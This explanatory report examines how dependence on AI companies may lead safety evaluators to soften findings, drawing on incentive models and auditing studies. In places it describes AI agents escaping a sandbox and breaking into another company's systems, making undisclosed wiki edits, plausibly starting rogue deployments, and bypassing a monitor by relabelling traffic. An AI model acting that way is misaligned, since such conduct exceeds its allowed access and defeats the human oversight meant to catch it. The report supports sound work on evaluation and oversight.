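# Pressure on AI Safety Evaluators and Auditors to Soften Unwelcome Findings

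## Who tests AI systems for danger, and what counts as a softened finding?

AI safety evaluators test AI models, and the companies that build them, for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. They might check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether a company would notice if its own AI system began to act against instructions. Companies use the results when deciding whether to release a model. Governments and the public have to take most of the results on trust because they lack access to the unreleased models and the companies' internal records.

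Nearly all evaluators depend on the company they assess. The company may employ or pay them, and even if it does neither, it usually decides whether they get access to its systems. The concern is that this dependence leads to softened findings. A softened finding is a reported conclusion that is milder than the evaluator's evidence supports, whether through wording, omission, a narrow question or delay. The definition does not depend on motive, so an evaluator can soften a finding without meaning to.

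### The evaluators and who lets them in

A company's own employees usually test its AI models first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the process in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Internal teams check whether a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it could, for example, substantially help someone develop a chemical weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards and the teams judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders may check that work, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. According to the Forum, the developer chooses when to bring them in and how extensive their assessment is.

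Outside testers, called third-party evaluators, include consulting firms, government institutes and nonprofits such as METR, which tests the most capable ("frontier") models. A red team is a group, inside or outside the company, that attacks the system to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who admits it to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety staff | The company | The company | The company |
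| Nonprofit, such as METR | The company and the nonprofit, by agreement | Mostly donors | The company |
| Commercial contractor, such as Accenture | The company | Usually the company | The company |
| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | The state | Taxpayers | The company, where no law compels it |
| Red team | Whoever commissions the attack | Whoever commissions the attack | The company |

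Developers can decline testing even by a publicly funded evaluator. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute. On 9 September, the day that report appeared, the company promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed incidents at its rival OpenAI.

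Getting in is also only part of independence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They add that evaluators must be able to repeat their tests and to keep going over time. They then looked at three joint exercises by government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute, in a 2025 exercise, wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record shows no sign that it ran a model itself. An evaluator in that position can contribute a good deal and still have no means of checking the result. (AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum conditions for independent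 third-party evaluations, starts one step later, with an evaluator who already has access.)

### From remote tests to desks inside the company

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models remotely. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a company typically gave the evaluator access to a version of its model through an online interface before release. The evaluator could prompt the model but saw little of how the company's staff used it or who was monitoring it. Such tests continue, and METR published a summary of one, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June 2026.

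An embedded assessment gives outsiders employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices. METR ran the first pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic fixed one in less than a day.

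METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, a broader study that drew on that pilot. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without human knowledge.

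The second pilot followed an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a sealed test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, four more than planned. They published the report on 26 August.

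On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators without waiting for others. He promised them "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Anthropic already published long risk reports, but Amodei wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singled out. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the evaluators would also have the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar commitment on access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

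Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. By November, Amodei (2026) was proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that frontier AI legislation include embedded evaluators.

### One finding, from scope to print

Take an invented case. A company lets AI agents work on its code, and a second AI system, the monitor, reads what the agents do and alerts staff to anything suspicious. An outside evaluator has three weeks to find out whether the monitor works. In 12 of 40 trials an agent copies confidential files to an outside server and no alert reaches anyone. The evaluator could write:

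> In 12 of 40 trials, an agent copied confidential files to an outside server and the monitor raised no alert. The company should not rely on this monitor while its agents can reach the internet.

Or it could write:

> The monitor detected most of the attempts we made. We identified opportunities to extend its coverage in certain settings, and the company is already working on them.

The second version contains nothing false, since 28 of 40 is most of them. But a reader could not tell from it what the number was, or that the evaluator thought the monitor was unfit for use.

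Findings can be softened before testing begins, when the company and the evaluator agree on a scope. The company might suggest testing only agents that staff start through the main coding tool, and the evaluator would then miss any failures elsewhere. METR's pilot at Anthropic found a weakness that a narrow scope could have hidden. The monitor covered only traffic that the company's software attributed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and METR could bypass it by changing one setting to relabel an agent's traffic. The monitor would have scored better in a test limited to correctly labelled traffic.

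A company can also restrict an evaluator's access. In the invented case, it might hand over old logs instead of the live monitor. Charnock and colleagues recount that the investigators at OpenAI faced real limits of this kind. They could not query the model involved or access infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They asked for a fuller set of transcripts and disclosed the constraints in their report. Such limits lead to a softened finding only if the evaluator leaves them out, for example by writing "we found no evidence of further failures" without stating them alongside that conclusion.

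How much testing reveals depends largely on the evaluator's effort. After the first few missed alerts, the evaluator can spend the last week finding out how far the problem goes, or move on to the next item in the plan and later call the misses isolated. Charnock and colleagues warn that a fixed end date may discourage people from pursuing an unexpected result. Weak attacks also hide problems, since almost any monitor will catch a clumsy agent.

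Whether 12 misses in 40 attempts is alarming depends on the threshold. If the parties have agreed that a monitor fails when it misses more than a third of attempts, this one passes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. The section covered the danger that AI systems could take over research and development, including building their own successors. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR put both judgements in the opening sentence of its summary, although including only the first would also have been accurate and much more comfortable for Anthropic.

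The most obvious place to soften a finding is the draft report. "Should not rely on" can become "could strengthen". Charnock and colleagues foresee pressure to leave a near miss out of the summary because nobody came to harm. The Frontier Model Forum lists faults that outside reviewers should look for in a company's safety argument, including selective use of supportive data and treating missing evidence as proof of safety. An evaluator's own draft can contain the same faults, but it can also be blunt. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

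The company normally sees the draft before the public does. It can point out errors and, depending on the contract, remove passages or stop publication. In the invented case, it might remove the figure of 12 in 40 as confidential, leaving the evaluator's warning without its supporting evidence. It might also ask for a delay. If the report comes out four months later, after the company has replaced the monitor, the strong version may be intact but of little use. Some delay is unavoidable. METR's judgement on the models of 15 July reached the public on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, and Anthropic's own report had appeared only in August. But because models change so fast, even an innocent delay means that readers learn about a risk after the company has moved on to other systems.

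### Corrections, secrets and honest doubt

A finding has been softened if its conclusion becomes milder between draft and publication without a change in the evidence to justify it. Suppose the company shows that the monitor did raise an alert in three of the 12 trials, in a channel the evaluator could not see. An evaluator who then changes the number of trials without an alert from 12 to nine has corrected an error. If the company instead objects only that "should not rely on" sounds harsh, and the evaluator changes the wording, the finding has been softened.

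Published accounts of company review sometimes let readers roughly apply this test. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Going by their account, the minor changes they made to wording, clarity and method after Anthropic's comments were corrections.

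Secrecy is harder to judge. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Few people would want an evaluator to publish working instructions for evading a monitor. Charnock and colleagues object to redactions that hide a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In the invented case, the company could fairly remove the explanation of how the agents escaped notice, but it would have less justification for removing the number of times the method worked.

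An evaluator who writes "We are unsure whether this would happen outside the test" is reporting an honest finding if they are unsure, and a firmer sentence would overstate the evidence. The same statement softens the finding if the evaluator has already seen the behavior in ordinary use.

An evaluator who tests only one tool and says so plainly has reported all that the evidence supports, even if that is little. A finding is softened when the evaluator lets readers take a narrow test as an answer to the broad question, or does not report problems seen outside the agreed scope.

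### Why outsiders can seldom tell

To spot a softened finding, a reader has to compare the published conclusion with the evidence behind it, but usually has only the conclusion. An evaluator's statement that company review changed nothing important, such as the one by Jurkovic et al., is useful, but outsiders can't check it because drafts stay private.

A report may also omit the evidence behind its conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed what important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot judge for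 themselves whether the evidence justified a stronger conclusion. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so honest evaluators might have read it differently.

Softening is also hard to identify because there is no known correct answer to compare a finding with. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, also notes that companies seldom make claims about risk in a form that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A mild report may be mild because the danger is small. A later accident can show that a reassuring conclusion was wrong, but not that anyone softened it, because the evaluator may have missed the problem.

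Omissions sometimes come to light in other ways. Nolan reported that researchers had discovered more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents made to a German programming wiki, which OpenAI had kept quiet about. No evaluator's report was involved, but the episode suggests that discovery tends to require evidence outsiders can see. The edits were on someone else's website, whereas an outsider would have no way to find a missed alert in a company's internal logs.

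Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect a good result. If so, published findings as a whole will understate the danger even if no one softens any of them.

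## Why would an honest evaluator understate a finding, and what do experiments show?

Some evaluators probably soften findings deliberately. They know the truth, weigh the consequences of reporting it, and decide what to write. Writers on conflicts of interest often assume that bias is a choice of this kind, and a simple formula shows which features of the arrangement between evaluator and company encourage it. People can also lean towards a client without noticing, and published findings can be too mild even when every evaluator has been honest. Researchers have tested parts of this on accountants, laboratory volunteers and pollution auditors in India.

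### When softening pays

An evaluator who has found something serious can write a soft report or a harsh one. Call the value of future work with the company, or of future access to its systems, V. The evaluator has a chance p_s of keeping it after a soft report and p_h after a harsh one. There is also a chance q that someone catches the softening, in which case the evaluator loses L, mostly in reputation and other clients. On average the soft report is worth p_s × V − q × L and the harsh report p_h × V. Softening therefore pays when

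(p_s − p_h) × V > q × L

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If V is 2 million dollars, p_s is 0.9, p_h is 0.6 and L is 5 million dollars, a soft report earns the evaluator 0.3 × 2 million, or 600,000 dollars, more on average than an honest one. When the chance of getting caught, q, is 5%, the expected loss is 250,000 dollars, so softening is profitable. At 20%, the expected loss rises to 1 million dollars, which exceeds the gain. Softening stops being profitable at q = 0.12, where the gain and the expected loss are equal.

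In this model, severe penalties do little to deter softening if it is unlikely to be caught. With a 1% chance of getting caught, L would have to exceed 60 million dollars to make honesty the better choice. If the company has no say in whether the evaluator gets future work, p_s equals p_h and the evaluator gains nothing by softening, even if q is tiny.

A harsh report does not always lose the evaluator work. A company that wants to convince sceptical customers or regulators gets little from an assessor known for mildness, so it may prefer one with a record of blunt reports, and p_h could then be as high as p_s. Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access in October despite METR's blunt review of its February risk report, though one case is weak evidence about the odds in general. The formula also leaves out conscience. An evaluator who would be ashamed to shade a report must add that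 shame to the right-hand side, and for many people it would be enough to rule out shading.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010, an early version of their 2012 article) models a similar calculation for credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In the model, the issuer selling the bond sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it. Because no issuer pays for a bad rating, an agency that has received bad news about a bond must choose between no fee and a false report. It inflates the rating whenever the fee is larger than what it expects to lose from damage to its reputation.

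That expected cost can be low even when the agency is fairly sure that the bond is bad, because investors find out only if the borrower defaults. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all bonds are good and never default, that bad ones default a quarter of the time, and that the agency's information is right 80% of the time. An agency that hears bad news and reports good news will then get caught in 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, of cases. In the other 80%, the borrower repays and investors never find out. Bolton and colleagues also assume that after a default investors can tell for certain whether the agency lied, which they concede is "somewhat extreme". For an AI evaluator, the closest equivalent to a default is an accident, which would rarely show whether anyone had softened a finding.

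The model predicts more rating inflation when a customer is large or returns often, when failures are rare, and when more investors take ratings at face value. The last two tend to occur together in a boom. An AI evaluator with one or two important clients resembles a rating agency with a large repeat customer, because losing one client would mean losing much of V.

### Honest opinions, selectively published

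Suppose several evaluators independently assess the same system and report exactly what they believe. Their estimates contain random errors, which are as likely to be too harsh as too mild. If the company publishes only the most favourable opinion, a practice called ratings shopping, the published result will be too mild on average even though no evaluator has softened anything. When the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of two opinions is too favourable by about 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the best of three by about 0.85.

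Suppose a monitor misses 30% of attacks, and evaluators' estimates of this rate have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A single estimate, published regardless of its value, will average 30%. If a company publishes only the lowest of two estimates, the published figure will average about 27%, and with three it will average about 26%. This bias is small, but it grows in proportion to the errors, and evaluators can disagree far more about a question such as how much a model would help a novice build a weapon. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) in which rating agencies always report truthfully, and noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to shop for a favorable rating. Evaluators who use the same methods, and so make the same mistakes, give a company less to choose from, but their estimates still contain those mistakes.

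A reader who knew that the company had commissioned three opinions could account for the two it did not publish. Similarly, the sophisticated investors in the model by Bolton and colleagues infer from a missing rating that the issuer saw a bad one and declined to buy it. The trusting investors do not change their opinion when a rating is missing. Readers of AI safety reports, trusting or not, will often be unable to make such an inference because they do not know how many assessments a company has commissioned or stopped.

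Competition can make this worse. A second rating could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another opinion to pick from. Bolton and colleagues found that, over a broad range of assumptions, a market with two agencies was less efficient than a market with one. If the same holds for AI, hiring more evaluators would help readers only if companies had to publish every evaluator's findings.

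In the model, requiring issuers to pay before they see the rating removes the agency's reason to inflate it. But an issuer can still shop for ratings by paying for two and publishing one, so Bolton and colleagues argue for compulsory disclosure of every rating an issuer requests. They warn that an agency paid regardless of its rating may put less effort into being accurate, so someone may need to oversee its methods. They also warn that disclosure addresses only explicit shopping, because an issuer that can guess which agency will be generous can ask only that one. An AI company could similarly end up with lenient evaluators over several years by rehiring whichever had been mildest, even if none of them softened a finding.

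### Bias that evaluators do not notice

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If the theory is right, many biased evaluators never make the calculation that the formula above describes.

People who are biased on purpose should be able to stop when they earn money for accuracy and their client will never see the answer. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. The first was a simpler test of whether professionals favour whoever hires them.

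Researchers gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five short cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one, a chain of sporting goods shops sold memberships for one year, three years or life, and counted all of the fees as income in the year it received them. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half read that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors in the first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those in the investor group.

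A few words about who the client was produced two extra approvals in every 25 cases. Nobody had to meet the client or defend an answer. The auditors also had reason to be strict. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". More experienced auditors did no better or worse than others. Still, the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.037, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 27). When the auditors gave their own figures for the disputed items, those working for the company were again more favourable to it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

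For each of the other two experiments, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same description of a company that was for sale. The agents first advised their buyer or seller in a report that both sides saw. Then they gave the experimenter a private valuation, which they were told to make as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents whose private valuation came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

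In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents suspected that their role had influenced them. When asked by how much, sellers' agents guessed that it had raised their figure by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents guessed that it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. These guesses account for only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

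How the agents were paid seemed to matter less than expected. Some received a flat 9 dollars, some received a payment that rose with their client's gains, and some depended on the client to reward them with future business worth up to 10 dollars. The pay scheme had no significant effect on the agents' private valuations, and even those on the flat fee leaned towards their own side. However, the experiment divided only 56 agents among three pay schemes and two sides, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

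In the last experiment, every agent received the flat fee, and Moore and colleagues varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and only exchanged papers, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about topics such as home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients were somewhat less biased than the rest, but this difference could have been due to chance. The agents were also overconfident, as 57% bet that their figure was within $1.5 million of the experts' and 25% were right.

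These results make it doubtful that a flat fee is enough to keep an evaluator neutral, but they do not show how biased an AI evaluator would be. The agents were advocates who had just argued for one side in public, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some may have repeated themselves in private to be consistent. None of them risked punishment for fraud, and 3 dollars is a small reward for setting a role aside. Evaluators also have a different role from the agents. A red team's job is to break the system, and if roles shape judgement this strongly, some of its members may judge the system to be more dangerous than it is.

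King (2002), however, found in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* that the bias disappeared when the people playing auditors belonged to groups that socially pressured them to conform to the group's goals. King was answering Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997), who had written that existing arrangements made objectivity "psychologically impossible" for auditors. Moore and colleagues reach a similar view, concluding that eliminating partisan allegiances may be the only way to eliminate conflicts of interest. King's result suggests that a rival allegiance, to a team or a profession, may also work. It may therefore matter a good deal whether embedded evaluators work beside people from their own organization or from the company, because they come to want the good opinion of the people around them.

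### What happened when plants in Gujarat could not choose their auditors

A laboratory valuation can be checked only against the opinion of a panel of experts. Because pollution has a true level, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues could find out how often real auditors misreported it and what would make them stop (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the system that the researchers studied, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could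 lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But the regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and hardly reviewed them. In the formula, L was large and q was close to zero.

Audit prices had adjusted to this. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (a little under 500 dollars) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often did not take all the measurements they reported.

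Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to a new system that made four changes and ran for two years.

| Change | How it worked | What it did to the auditor's incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers picked each plant's auditor | A plant could not drop an auditor over a harsh report or shop for a mild one |
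| Central payment | A common pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year | The plant had no hold over the fee, which covered the cost of real measurements |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks | False readings were more likely to come to light |
| Accuracy bonus, second year only | The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Inaccurate reporting cost the auditor money |

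Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges back-check plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

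The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, but auditors working under it still reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, where the back-checks found 14%.

The better terms changed what a given firm reported, rather than just attracting more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues could check this because many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 of the 34 firms in the second year). These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. This is good news for anyone trying to reform evaluation, since it is easier to rewrite a contract than to find better people.

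Readings that cluster just under a legal limit suggest that auditors understated them deliberately. The Gujarat experiment is therefore strong evidence about deliberate softening and about the freedom to pick a lenient auditor, but weaker evidence about unconscious softening. Back-checks and bonuses might not correct a bias that the auditor is unaware of. Moore and colleagues also paid for accuracy and still got biased answers.

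Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison group. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping these readings, because the plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty. The improvement was clearest for water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Nearly all of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against plants less than 50% over it.

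The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the changes would work well alone. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor can take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers, or accept a side payment from the plant. And a randomly assigned auditor still needs to be paid enough to take the measurements.

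The bonus's effect can be partly separated from that of the other changes because the bonus started a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because it assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Back-checks may also have had an effect of their own, since audit firms that had recently had a back-check at an old-system plant reported more accurately at such plants afterwards.

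Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call this rough estimate far from definitive. They caution that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the study, the researchers later pressed their findings on Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

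### Factory auditors who come back

In 2012 a fire in a Pakistani factory killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) mentions the case as one reason to ask what determines whether auditors find and report such dangers. The study analysed nearly 17,000 audits in which one large auditing firm checked almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries against the codes of conduct their customers imposed.

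Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited the same factory before, when it had less experience or training, and when it was all male. Short and colleagues suggest two reasons for the effect of familiarity. Returning auditors may concentrate on the problems they noticed last time and overlook new ones, and they may come to see things as the factory's managers do. The second would count as softening, but overlooking new problems or missing violations because of poor training would not.

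This study was observational, and nobody went back to count the actual violations. Suppliers who pay for their own audits may run better factories, and a factory may have fixed its problems by the time the same auditor returns, so there may have been fewer violations to report. The result about payment is much more convincing because it fits the findings in Gujarat, where the researchers could rule out that sort of explanation.

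### Where there is no chimney to measure

Duflo and colleagues could catch a false reading because another team could measure the same chimney days later with the same kind of equipment. Some AI evaluations allow a similar check. If an evaluator reports that a monitor missed 12 of 40 attacks, a second team can run the same attacks against the same monitor and compare results. This check requires the company to keep the old version running and give the second team access.

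Even then, a back-check would test only part of the evaluator's work. If a second team finds more weaknesses, it may be more skilled rather than more honest. Rerunning the first team's attacks would show whether it counted correctly, but not whether it stopped looking when the results became awkward.

Broader judgements are even harder to check. METR judged that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and nobody could confirm that by repeating a measurement. Another evaluator could only offer another opinion. This also makes it difficult to reward accuracy. In Gujarat, an auditor's bonus depended on how closely their figures matched the back-check, but AI evaluators paid more for matching a second opinion would have a reason to guess what the other evaluator would say.

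It might be possible to test an evaluator's candour by creating a flaw that the tester already knows about. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and watches whether the monitor reports it. In AI, someone could plant a flaw in a model or a monitoring system and check whether the evaluator's published findings included it. This would measure candour about that one flaw. It would also need an insider's help, and a company that knew where the flaw was would be poorly suited to judge the result.

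The changes to assignment and payment don't depend on having a chimney to measure, but they would not have quite the same effect as in Gujarat. If evaluators were paid from a common pool, the company would no longer control their fee. But if it still decided who could see its unreleased models, it would have other ways to punish a harsh report, and p_h could stay below p_s. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and more offers to take part than it needed.

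Duflo and colleagues also note that when auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, it may be better to assign them for more than a year. This probably applies to AI evaluators, since an outsider may need weeks just to understand how a company monitors its own agents. But in the factory audits, teams with a returning member reported fewer violations. A separate team for back-checks would bring in people who had never worked with the company, but they would have to learn its systems from scratch.

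## How do money, equity and job prospects tie AI evaluators to the companies they assess?

AI companies pay some of the evaluators who test them and give others free use of their models. An evaluator may also do other business with the company, be partly owned by one of its rivals, rely on donors who own AI shares, or employ people who used to work at the company or would like to. Critics and the evaluators themselves have documented many of these ties. Evidence that a tie changed a finding is much rarer, and most of it comes from outside safety testing: a mathematics benchmark, a public ranking of chatbots, and New York City's audits of hiring software.

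### Fees and free computing

Some evaluators charge the companies they test. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, generally asks for a market rate and argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in any established industry. According to Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

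These rules exclude an explicit bonus for favourable findings, but they can't stop a client from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, even agents paid a flat fee tended to favour their clients. There is no public evidence that Apollo has softened a finding for a paying client. Apollo also promotes its own product for monitoring AI agents, Watcher. That gives it a commercial reason to lean towards harsher findings, since customers who worry about their agents will buy more monitoring.

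Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models while also being its business partner and customer. Under a partnership that the companies announced in September 2026, Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will red-team the models and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code among Anthropic's customers.

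The fees probably matter less to Accenture than they would to a small nonprofit. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, that would be $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion. Faculty is far smaller and could depend on the money much more. The rest of the relationship may be a bigger problem. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a report that Claude was unsafe would embarrass consultants who had just installed it for a client. But Anthropic has good reason not to offend such a large customer, which might make it easier for Accenture to be blunt.

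When it announced the deal, Anthropic conceded that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not exist yet. A month later, it wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The work with Accenture is too new to show whether the tie affects any findings.

METR has gone further than most in refusing money. It says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that it cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. It does accept "significant free tokens" from the companies. Tokens are the small units of text that companies use to charge for their models, so METR is in effect getting free computing. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

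A blog post hostile to METR, flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, says METR used roughly $400,000 in OpenAI credits to investigate the July accident. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic and used free tokens mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Free tokens for testing a company's own model are hard to object to. If METR had to buy them, its donors' money would go to the company under assessment, which would do little to make METR more independent. Free tokens for general research and engineering are more like a grant, because they save METR money it would otherwise have to raise.

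METR was getting free tokens from AI companies when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, but its review was still harsh. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used AI. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Free tokens therefore do not guarantee a gentle review, but nobody can observe whether METR would have been harsher without them.

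### Investors and donors

In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models and might be asked to evaluate Anthropic itself. OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman (2026) discusses the case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critique of evaluators' conflict-of-interest rules, and notes that the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment agreement, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the shares.

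If Goodfire's tie to Anthropic did bias it, a report on OpenAI might be too harsh, since Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals. Goodfire might also be too cautious, if its staff tried too hard to look fair. An evaluator's tie to a competitor of the company it assesses is a conflict of interest, but it is not obviously a reason to expect softened findings.

Donors also link evaluators to AI companies indirectly. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), maps the connections around the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also give to charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and has long funded work to reduce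 the risk of AI catastrophe.

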